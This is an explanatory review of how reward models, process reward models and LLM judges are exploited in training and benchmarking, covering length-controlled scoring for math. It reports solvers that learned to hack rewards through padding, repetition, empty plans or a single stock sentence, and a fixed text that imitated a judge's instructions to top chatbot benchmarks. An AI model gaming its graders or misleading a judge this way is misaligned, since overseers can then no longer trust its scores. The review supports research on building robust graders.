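One of their solutions shows how the sum can go wrong. It rotates a complex number about a point in three steps of planning followed by six of calculation. The sum gives the planning steps values of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and every calculation step a negative value, so training on it would make planning more likely and calculation less likely. The minimum gives all nine steps small negative values, the largest for the first step that the PRM scored as wrong. Cheng and colleagues regard the PRM's low scores as deserved, although the solution's final answer, $6-5i$, is correct. Whether or not the scores are right, a PRM has less to mark wrong in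 a plan than in a calculation because a plan contains few claims.

Solvers trained on the sum learned to plan without solving. Given a trigonometric expression to evaluate, one wrote a response laid out like a careful solution, with seven numbered headings about which identities to use and a sentence or two under each, but never worked out the value.

To compare the two rules, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight solutions per problem. Some runs used only the PRM's scores, while others also used a verifier on a tenth of the problems.

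| Training reward | Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original solver) | 39.5 |
| PRM, sum | about 30 |
| PRM, minimum | 49.3 |
| PRM, minimum, with some known answers | 53.3 |
| Verifier only | 48.3 |

The runs that used the sum collapsed at iteration 25, with or without the known answers, and the table shows their accuracy at iteration 80. For the other trained solvers, it shows figures from each run's best checkpoint.

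It is not clear how much adding known answers to the minimum helps, because nearly all of the 4-point lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy averaged 45.4% without known answers and 46.0% with them.

The known answers made a clearer difference to stability. The run with known answers for a tenth of the problems remained stable. With the PRM alone, the solver began to hack the reward at iteration 270, when the PRM's reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in all their PRM-only experiments, and the solvers eventually wrote replies with no mathematics in them. Using the minimum therefore delays reward hacking considerably but doesn't prevent it.

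Using the minimum did not remove every incentive to change the number of steps either. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward once per step, which penalises longer solutions in the same way as the $1-Km$ formula. Their software treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the solver stopped leaving blank lines and wrote everything as one very long step. They removed this incentive by basing the correction on the maximum permitted length instead of the number of steps.

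### Rewards that rise with repetition

Repeating true statements is an easy way to make a solution longer without adding false ones. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in training runs with several reward models. Their repeat score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the same sequences of words recur.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with either an ordinary PRM or PQM, a PRM that learns how the scores of neighbouring steps should compare. In both cases, the reward rose quickly while accuracy declined. The solutions grew longer, and their repeat scores came close to the maximum. These results come from training curves, which show the direction of the changes more clearly than their size.

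Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative called conditional reward modeling (CRM). Their model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ is where the solution first goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that a solution with $T$ steps stays right to the end is then

$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big),$$

and the reward for step $t$ is $\log(1-h(t))$. These rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, so every step's reward is tied to the probability of a correct result.

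With CRM, the solver's accuracy kept improving and its output did not become repetitive. The table compares the rewards, and its last column is the plain average over all six of the paper's benchmarks.

| Training reward | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 13.3 | 36.6 |
| PRM with the minimum (Cheng and colleagues' method) | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
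| CRM | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Verifier | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| CRM and verifier | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

The AIME results warrant caution. Adding a verifier to CRM lowered the number of AIME problems solved from 13 to 10 out of 30, but raised accuracy on the other five benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute CRM's resistance to repetition to the link between steps and outcome, but the sign of the reward may be enough to explain it. The reward is the logarithm of $1-h(t)$, which is a probability, so it can't be positive. A repeated statement gets a reward of 0 if it is certainly right ($h = 0$) and a negative reward if there is any doubt. The paper's advantage formula adds up the rewards of all later steps. If the researchers applied it unchanged to an ordinary PRM with scores between 0 and 1, each repeated step would have earned extra reward. The experiment would then compare two ways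 of combining scores as well as two reward models. Training with the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores would help separate the two explanations.

Checking the final answers doesn't rule out repetition. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, with the minimum rule and some known answers, but doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. Until iteration 360, the solver's long and repetitive solutions were all wrong. At iteration 361, it began producing repetitive solutions that the verifier accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

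They then used a program to detect solutions with repeated text and gave them no credit. This didn't help much, because the solver learned to repeat itself in different words.

### How much of a reward gain is style

The incentives described so far came largely from step counts. Tiwari and colleagues provide evidence that a solver can also learn to exploit a PRM's bias toward certain wording. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, with only a PRM's score as the reward. One run used the last step's score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and the other used the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Neither scoring rule directly rewards extra steps.

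A solver trained against the Skywork PRM learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Its average reward on the training problems rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

To find out how much of the gain came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues tested the solver on AIME 2025 and had its solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average reward |
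|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that. The paper attributes 43% of the gain (0.169/0.395) to style.

The solutions from before training were not also rephrased for comparison. If rephrasing lowers scores in general, some of the 0.169 is a side effect of rephrasing. On PRM-BiasBench, rephrasing lowered scores from the larger Skywork PRM by 0.02 on average. If it lowered the original solutions' scores by the same amount, the share due to style would fall to 38%. If it lowered them by 0.05, the share would fall to 30%.

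The remaining 57% may not reflect better mathematics. Rephrasing changes words and sentence structure but can leave a solution's length, number of steps and overall plan intact. If the PRM favours any of these, presentation accounts for more than 43%. Tiwari and colleagues call the remainder a content component, but the solver's accuracy gives little reason to think its reasoning improved much.

This result is compatible with the tiny effects of rewording on PRM-BiasBench. GPT-4o did that rewording without optimizing for the score. Training samples many wordings from the solver and reinforces those that score slightly better, so it can find wording that GPT-4o would rarely produce. The smaller Skywork PRM used in training may also be easier to mislead.

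With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 iterations, and accuracy fell to zero. The solver answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high. Using the lowest step score as the reward protects against padding with correct steps, but it also means any mathematical claim could lower the reward, so a solver that can't solve the problems does best by making none.

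The conditions in these runs made reward hacking especially likely. When a solver gets at most one problem in thirty right, the PRM has few correct solutions to reinforce, and exploiting the PRM's errors may be the only way to get more reward. Cheng and colleagues started with a solver that could already answer about 72% of the MATH500 problems correctly, and PRM scores did improve its accuracy for a while. Tiwari and colleagues also trained on a single year's AIME problems and report only one run for each PRM. Their study shows that such failures can happen, but the 43% figure is not an estimate of how much style contributes in training generally.

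### When a reward for form improves accuracy

Rewarding a solver only for the format and length of its solutions can also make it more accurate in mathematics, as *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports. Taken alone, this result might suggest that a grader's preference for well-presented solutions of a certain length is harmless or even useful.

The results are compatible if the solver can already do more mathematics than its answers show. Suppose it can work out 60% of the problems, but in a quarter of those cases it runs out of space or doesn't put its answer where the verifier can find it, so its measured accuracy is 45%. A reward for complete, properly formatted solutions could raise this to 60% without teaching the solver any mathematics. For a solver that can work out only one problem in thirty, the same improvement would raise accuracy from 2.5% to 3.3%. Tiwari and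 colleagues' solver had almost no hidden ability of this kind.

A simple rule about form also stops having an effect once the solver has learned to follow it. If all the solutions in a group satisfy a format rule, each one's reward equals the group's mean, so GRPO favors none of them. A length reward that peaks at a moderate length works in much the same way, but one that keeps rising with length would encourage padding. A PRM's scores rarely tie exactly, so some solution nearly always scores higher, and GRPO magnifies the difference even if it reflects only wording.

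If this explanation is right, a format reward should help less when the solver already writes well-formed solutions. Rahman and colleagues' solver had learned its format from 113,000 worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. When they assigned rewards by coin toss, its accuracy on three benchmarks stayed at 29.7%, so further training alone did not improve it. A reward for format and length would have been a more direct test, but they did not try one on this solver.

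The length of training matters too. The PRM-only solver that Cheng and colleagues trained with the minimum rule gained nearly 10 percentage points before it began to hack the reward. If they had stopped at iteration 200, the run would have looked like a success. Early gains under a biased grader may come from better-formed solutions, and the bias may do its damage later, when the solver has little left to gain by improving them.

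That possibility also affects how to interpret the successful runs. Cheng and colleagues compared PRM rewards with a verifier, but not with a reward for format and length alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the solver's improvement came from the PRM's judgement of the mathematics and how much from learning to present complete answers.

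## Can an answer with no mathematics in it score well?

Some graders give high scores to answers that contain no mathematics. On a chatbot benchmark, a fixed text that answered no question beat GPT-4's answers in most comparisons. Several LLM judges also accepted a blank space or the word "Solution" as a correct answer to a math problem, even though they were given the reference answer. Length bias cannot explain either result, because the texts were short. Rule-based verifiers rarely make this mistake, but they reject many correct answers because of how the solver wrote them.

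### A fixed text that topped chatbot benchmarks

A null model returns the same text whatever the question, so it works as a control. If a benchmark measures the quality of answers, a null model should score close to the bottom. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested null models on three benchmarks of general conversation. In AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500), a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. In MT-Bench (80 questions), the judge gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The judge was always GPT-4-1106-Preview, which had also written the reference answers for AlpacaEval.

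| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, mark out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

These scores came from text that imitated the structure of the judge's own instructions, so the judge could not correctly identify the question and answers it was supposed to compare. A handwritten version reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%, and automated tuning raised it to 86.5%. The tuning used a public set of other questions, so the text did not depend on knowing the benchmark's questions. A weakness for persuasive writing does not explain the scores, because the researchers had first tried texts that praised themselves or claimed to meet every criterion, and these won less than 1% of the time.

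Two simple defences failed. Even when the exact wording of the judge's instructions was kept secret, a text tuned on paraphrased instructions won about nine times in ten with Llama 3 as the judge. A filter for text with unusually high perplexity did not catch the handwritten version.

With weaker judges, the handwritten text had a length-controlled win rate of only 2.9% (Llama 3 8B) and 0.4% (Llama 3 70B). Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that these models are harder to mislead with false instructions because they follow instructions less well. Tuning the text raised the rates to 95.4% and 95.1%.

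The null model's length-controlled win rate was higher than its raw one because its text was short. On Arena-Hard-Auto it averaged 205 tokens, against 662 for the best verified model. Length control estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. LLM judges tend to choose the longer answer (GPT-4 did so in 68% of comparisons on an earlier AlpacaEval set, and people in 64%), so the correction raises the win rate of a model that wins with short answers. It raised the null model's odds of winning from about 3.3 to 1 to 6.4 to 1. This increase was not reasonable, because the judge had been misled about what the two answers were and had not compared them.

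These results come from general chat benchmarks and a judge released in 2023, and the study excludes scoring against known answers. There appears to be no published rerun with a judge from 2025 or 2026. The study shows that answers can score highly on such a benchmark without being good, but the 86.5% figure doesn't indicate how a current judge would score the same text.

### Blank answers to math problems

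Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a response with no mathematics in it can often score well, even when the judge has the correct answer to compare it with. They noticed the problem when a solver in training began to write little more than a stock opening phrase and its judge kept rewarding it.

They then tested ten responses with no content. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution" or a promise to solve the problem step by step, some in other languages. Each judge received the problem, the reference answer and the response, and had to reply yes or no. The prompt for the general-purpose models included an instruction to answer no if a response was unclear or incomplete.

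The table gives the percentage of these responses that each judge accepted, averaged over all ten.

| Judge | School word problems | MATH | AIME | All five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 |
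| o1 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The last column includes two sets of general questions. On the three math sets alone, the average is 87% for Llama 3 70B, 73% for Qwen2.5 72B and 20% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Averaging over the ten responses also hides the worst cases. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems, and o1 accepted the step-by-step opening on 37.3% of the word problems.

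A model can agree closely with human graders on ordinary answers and still accept empty responses. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders, almost as high as GPT-4o's 0.90, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often as GPT-4o did. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, also accepted more of the empty responses than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which combined good agreement with fairly few false positives.

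### Why a judge might accept a blank

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judge models solve the problem themselves, find that their own answer matches the reference, and accept the response without checking it. The researchers sometimes saw Claude 4 do this.

To test the idea, they removed the problem from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the word problems, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. These drops fit the explanation, because a judge can't solve a problem it hasn't seen. They also suggest the judge is unlikely to have been mistaking the reference answer for the response, since the reference was still in the prompt. But on one of the general sets, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

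A judge that reasons before its verdict should accept more answers with no mathematics if it uses the reasoning to solve the problem itself. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5 7B's acceptance rate on the word problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. But Llama 3 8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%, so the effect depends on the model.

If judges accept empty responses on the problems they can solve, they should accept fewer on harder problems. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5 72B do accept fewer on AIME than on the word problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepts more, although it is the model in which the researchers saw the hypothesised behaviour. Llama 3 70B accepted 89.1% of the empty responses on AIME, and it almost certainly can't solve close to that share of the problems.

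Some judges may instead accept any response that doesn't contradict the reference, including a blank one. That would resemble the preference for consistency over correctness that may lead PRMs to over-credit steps. Comparing how often a judge accepts blank responses on problems it can and cannot solve would help separate the two explanations.

### Training a verifier to reject empty responses

Zhao and colleagues also trained verifiers to resist such responses. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 examples labelled incorrect. To make these examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write worked solutions and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical one is just a statement that one needs to find two sets and their intersection. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data to produce the Master-RMs. None of the ten test responses appeared in the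 added examples.

The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8%. Neither accepted any on the math sets. Their grading of ordinary answers did not get worse. The smaller model's agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

It is less clear how much the 20,000 added sentences contributed. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses. An earlier verifier, trained from that model on the original 160,000 examples alone, accepted only 1.1% overall and almost none in mathematics. Most of the improvement therefore came before the new examples, which mainly helped on general questions. Some of it may also come from the trained verifiers having their own prompt, which describes the response as only the final step of a solution.

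Training a verifier on graded answers doesn't always stop it from accepting empty ones. General-Verifier, another fine-tuned model in the same tests, accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the MATH problems. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that empty characters and garbled text easily fooled verifiers that write out their reasoning first, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Verifiers trained to give a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

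Together, the two studies suggest that combining training with a direct verdict helps protect a grader against answers with no mathematics, although the evidence comes from only a handful of models. General-Verifier reasons before it answers, while the Master-RMs and their predecessor give a verdict immediately. A direct verdict doesn't offer protection by itself, since Llama 3 70B also replied with only yes or no.

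Huang and colleagues also show that a more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a small verifier and tested it on answers that a rule-based program had not accepted. It accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and its precision also improved. But a solver trained against it learned to exploit it, which did not happen with the original model.

### A small check on a newer grader

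In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) included blank answers when they checked their grader, gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the grader the problem, the correct answer and a candidate answer, and told it to reject placeholders and incomplete answers.

The grader accepted 3 of 60 empty answers to math problems and none of 40 to science questions. Those three were its only errors in 473 test cases, which also included wrong answers, answers off by one and correct answers in different notation. With only 60 empty math answers, the true rate of accepting them could be from about 1% to 14%. This is much better than the large open models of 2024, but the test covered only one grader and one kind of empty response, and did not measure how the grader handles stock openings.

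When Gupta and colleagues drew 3,000 answers to science questions from Qwen3 14B, 358 were empty. A grader that accepted 5% of such blanks would pass about 18, adding 0.6 percentage points to the solver's measured accuracy. A grader that accepted 67%, the rate for Qwen2.5 72B on all ten empty responses, would add 8 points. Their software automatically marks empty answers wrong, but a rule for blanks would not catch an answer containing only the word "Solution".

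### Verifiers that reject correct answers

Rule-based verifiers rarely accept an empty response, because it contains no answer to compare. Their usual mistake is to reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used programs on answers to math problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers accepted were correct, but the programs rejected about 14% of the correct answers overall and 22% on the hardest dataset. For example, such programs can fail to match 90° with $0.5\pi$ or "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

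Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. They write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between the two is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that ignores correctness. Their review includes these results:

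| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted (%) | Correct responses rejected (%) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, on MATH500 | 0 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
| LLM verifier, on MATH500 | 33.6 | 16.2 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, on answers with artificial errors | 2.0 | 39.2 | 0.59 |

The last two have similar values of $J$ but err in opposite directions. Given 500 correct and 500 wrong responses, the LLM verifier would pass 419 correct and 168 wrong ones, so 71% of what it passed would be correct. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, would pass 304 correct and 10 wrong ones, or 97% correct. However, the wrong responses used to test AceMath-7B-RM were artificially corrupted and may have been easier to detect than a solver's own mistakes.

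AceMath-7B-RM also shows that learned graders are not always lenient. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. In mathematics, rule-based programs err mostly by rejecting correct work and LLM verifiers by accepting wrong work, but both have exceptions. One rule-based program in their review accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

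Programs that recent models write to check other models' work also tend to be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for agent tasks, which involve using tools and changing files or data rather than solving math problems. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21.1–70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected 79.2–96.3% of the invalid ones.

Gupta and Joshi find that when a verifier supplies the training reward, the effect of its errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the solver can learn to trigger them. In one experiment they review, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered final accuracy on MATH500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the verifier accepted any response containing a particular word. The solver learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate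 verifier.

An empty response is about the easiest trigger a solver could find, because it requires no mathematics and works on many problems. If the solver learns which problems it works on, a judge that accepts 5% of empty responses could do more harm in training than a rule-based program that rejects 14% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the Master-RMs' resistance to empty responses has been shown only on fixed test sets, not against a solver learning to get around these judges.

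### What these failures share with formatting bias

The form of an answer can change the verdict even when the mathematics stays the same. None of the ten responses that Zhao and colleagues tested contains any mathematics, so a grader that looked only at the mathematics would treat them alike. But on the school word problems, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time, "The solution" 7.6%, the Spanish translation of "Solution" 1.9%, and the Japanese translation 0.5%.

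Rule-based verifiers show a similar sensitivity when they reject correct work. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four setups of common math verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. For one setup, 93.0% of the failures on rewrites it was meant to handle were formatting bias in the strict sense, caused by spaces and punctuation.

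Accepting a blank response is a more basic failure than ordinary formatting bias, where the grader may still assess the solution but give it too much credit for its layout. A grader that accepts a blank has not properly compared it with the reference, so adjusting its scores for headings or LaTeX would not help. The null model also relied on layout, but used it to confuse the judge about what it was grading.

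A bias towards longer answers would count against these texts, so it can't explain why a judge accepts a blank space, the shortest of the ten responses. The longest, a seven-word sentence, didn't consistently do better. On MATH, Llama 3 70B accepted the blank space 92.4% of the time and the sentence 70.0%, while GPT-4o accepted the blank space 29.0% of the time and the sentence 42.6%.

Testing a grader only on matched rewrites of real solutions would miss these failures, because both versions contain mathematics to assess. To find them, the test set must also include blank answers and stock phrases, which a grader should never accept.

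## How does length-controlled scoring work, and does it suit mathematics?

Length-controlled scoring estimates what a grader would have decided if both answers had been equally long. On chatbot benchmarks, it makes rankings harder to manipulate and brings them closer to human rankings. It suits mathematics less well, because a solution's length is often related to whether it is correct, and an adjustment based on length alone can't separate length bias from a deserved difference in score. When Zheng and colleagues applied two such adjustments to math solutions, their process reward model chose fewer correct solutions.

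### The length-controlled win rate

For each instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge returns the probability that the model's answer is better than the reference model's, here called the baseline. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what it would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference between model $m$'s answer $z_m$ and the baseline $b$'s answer $z_b$ to instruction $x$:

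$$q=\sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

The model term is the difference in overall strength. In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the preference follows length, and the tanh function limits the effect of large length differences. Its value is 0.76 for an answer that is one standard deviation longer and only 0.995 for one that is three standard deviations longer. The instruction term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, $\gamma_x$, and the $\psi$ values give its effect on each model.

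To get the length-controlled win rate, they drop the length term and average the predictions over all instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then $0.8\times\tanh(1)=0.61$, and the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.81)$, or 69%. The correction removes the length term, which lowers the prediction to $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. If the answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the prediction would be 40%, and the correction would raise it to 55%. The null model's fixed text was short, so the correction helped it in this way.

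The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 55% into 45%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties from all the models together, then fit the other terms for each model separately. A model's $\phi$ therefore depends on whether it does better on the instructions where its answer is relatively long. This is a reasonable way to detect a judge's bias toward longer answers in chat, but in mathematics $\phi$ can reflect correctness instead, because a solver may write long solutions to the problems it can solve and short ones to the rest.

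### What the correction achieved on AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, to see how easily a model could raise its score by writing more.

| Model | Raw win rate (%): concise / standard / verbose | Length-controlled (%): concise / standard / verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
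| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |

The correction removed most of GPT-4's gain from verbosity and nearly all of Mixtral's. Claude 2.1 still gained, but that doesn't necessarily mean the correction failed, because asking for more detail can produce more useful content as well as more words.

Models with short answers rose in the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A Mistral model tuned on preference pairs, whose answers were longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

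The ranking also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The size of the rise also depends on which human ranking is used. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with an August 2024 Arena ranking that covered more models, and found a rise only from 0.944 to 0.953. The rise was larger, from 0.917 to 0.969, against a version of the same ranking that Arena had corrected for length. One would expect this if human voters also have some preference for long answers.

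These correlations all measure agreement with human preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A math benchmark needs to measure correctness, and a preference score does not do that even after it is corrected for length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced it with four features: an answer's length in tokens and its counts of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists.

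Arena's ordinary scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength $\beta$ and predicts that A beats B with probability $\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B)$. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, style control adds the differences in style to this prediction:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

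Each $z_k$ is a difference in one feature and each $w_k$ is the weight that voters give it. The ranking then uses only the strengths $\beta$. For length, the difference is relative:

$$z=\frac{\text{len}(A)-\text{len}(B)}{\text{len}(A)+\text{len}(B)}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model, but Arena uses the same style weights for all models, so a single model's habits have less influence on the estimated effect of length.

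Length was the dominant feature, and the Markdown features had much less effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Other versions control for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. A separate human-preference ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* controls for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

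Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational and may miss features related to both length and quality. They give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes the answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better. This is the normal case in mathematics, because the steps are a large part of what a grader has to assess.

### Subtracting the part of a reward that length predicts

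The AlpacaEval regression needs to know which model wrote each answer and which instruction it responds to. A reward model's scores often come without model labels, so Huang, Qiu and colleagues propose a method that needs only each answer's score and length. They assume that the score $r(x)$ is the sum of a calibrated reward $r^*(x)$ and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(|x|)$$

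One way to control for length is to estimate the bias by averaging the scores of answers of about the same length, then subtract that estimate from each score. A more refined version uses locally weighted regression, which fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight. Suppose a long answer scores 3.1 and a short one 2.8, but answers of those lengths average 2.9 and 2.3. The calibrated scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so the short answer wins.

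The method needs no retraining and takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers. But it is valid only if answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Otherwise the local average includes real differences in quality as well as bias, and subtracting it removes both.

Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, locally weighted regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. It raised the benchmark score by an average of 2.93 points, compared with 2.18 for a fixed length penalty and 3.11 for the two combined.

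Part of this gain probably arises because choosing the shorter answer on RewardBench is right 60% of the time. Scaling the subtraction up to 1.4 times the estimated bias worked better, with an average gain of 3.14 points. At that setting, the method favors short answers rather than only removing the advantage of long ones. The benchmark's math pairs also tend to reward favoring short answers, because their human-written solutions are short. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the correction would help choose among machine-written solutions.

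Correcting for length with one curve fitted to scores from all subjects could penalise long math solutions for a bias that a model shows mainly in chat. For example, the scores of the reward model InternLM2-20B had a correlation of 0.37 with length on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench the model showed a large preference for elaborate answers in chat and almost none in mathematics.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues also used calibrated rewards to train chatbots. With one reward model, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.4%, compared with 41.8% under the original rewards, and its answers were 22% shorter. Its average on eight other benchmarks, including a set of school word problems, fell from 62.7 before training to 61.9 with the calibrated rewards and 60.5 with the original ones. The paper gives no separate result for mathematics.

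### How length and correctness become entangled

In the example of 200 solutions, the unbiased grader's pass rates for long and short solutions differed by 21 points only because more of the long ones were correct. Calibration would subtract that difference as if it were bias. Long correct solutions would then have an adjusted pass rate of 69%, compared with 90% for short correct ones, so the correction would introduce a bias against length.

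More generally, suppose a grader's score is $s=a\,c+\lambda\,\ell$ plus noise, where $c$ is correctness, $\ell$ is length and $\lambda$ is the true length bias. If correctness rises by $\delta$ for each unit of length, a regression of the score on length alone gives a slope of

$$\lambda+a\,\delta.$$

Subtracting this leaves $a\,(c-\delta\,\ell)$ plus noise. The subtraction removes the true bias $\lambda$ but introduces a new bias of $-a\,\delta$. The new bias grows in magnitude as the grader responds more strongly to correctness (a larger $a$).

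The relationship can also run the other way. Hard problems tend to have long solutions that are often wrong, so in a mixed set of problems $\delta$ may be negative. The correction then gives long solutions a bonus. Suppose solutions to easy problems average 200 tokens and a score of 0.9, while those to hard problems average 600 tokens and 0.5. A line through these points falls by 0.1 for every 100 tokens. Now take two solutions to the same hard problem:

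| Solution | Length | Score | Score predicted from length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 700 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |

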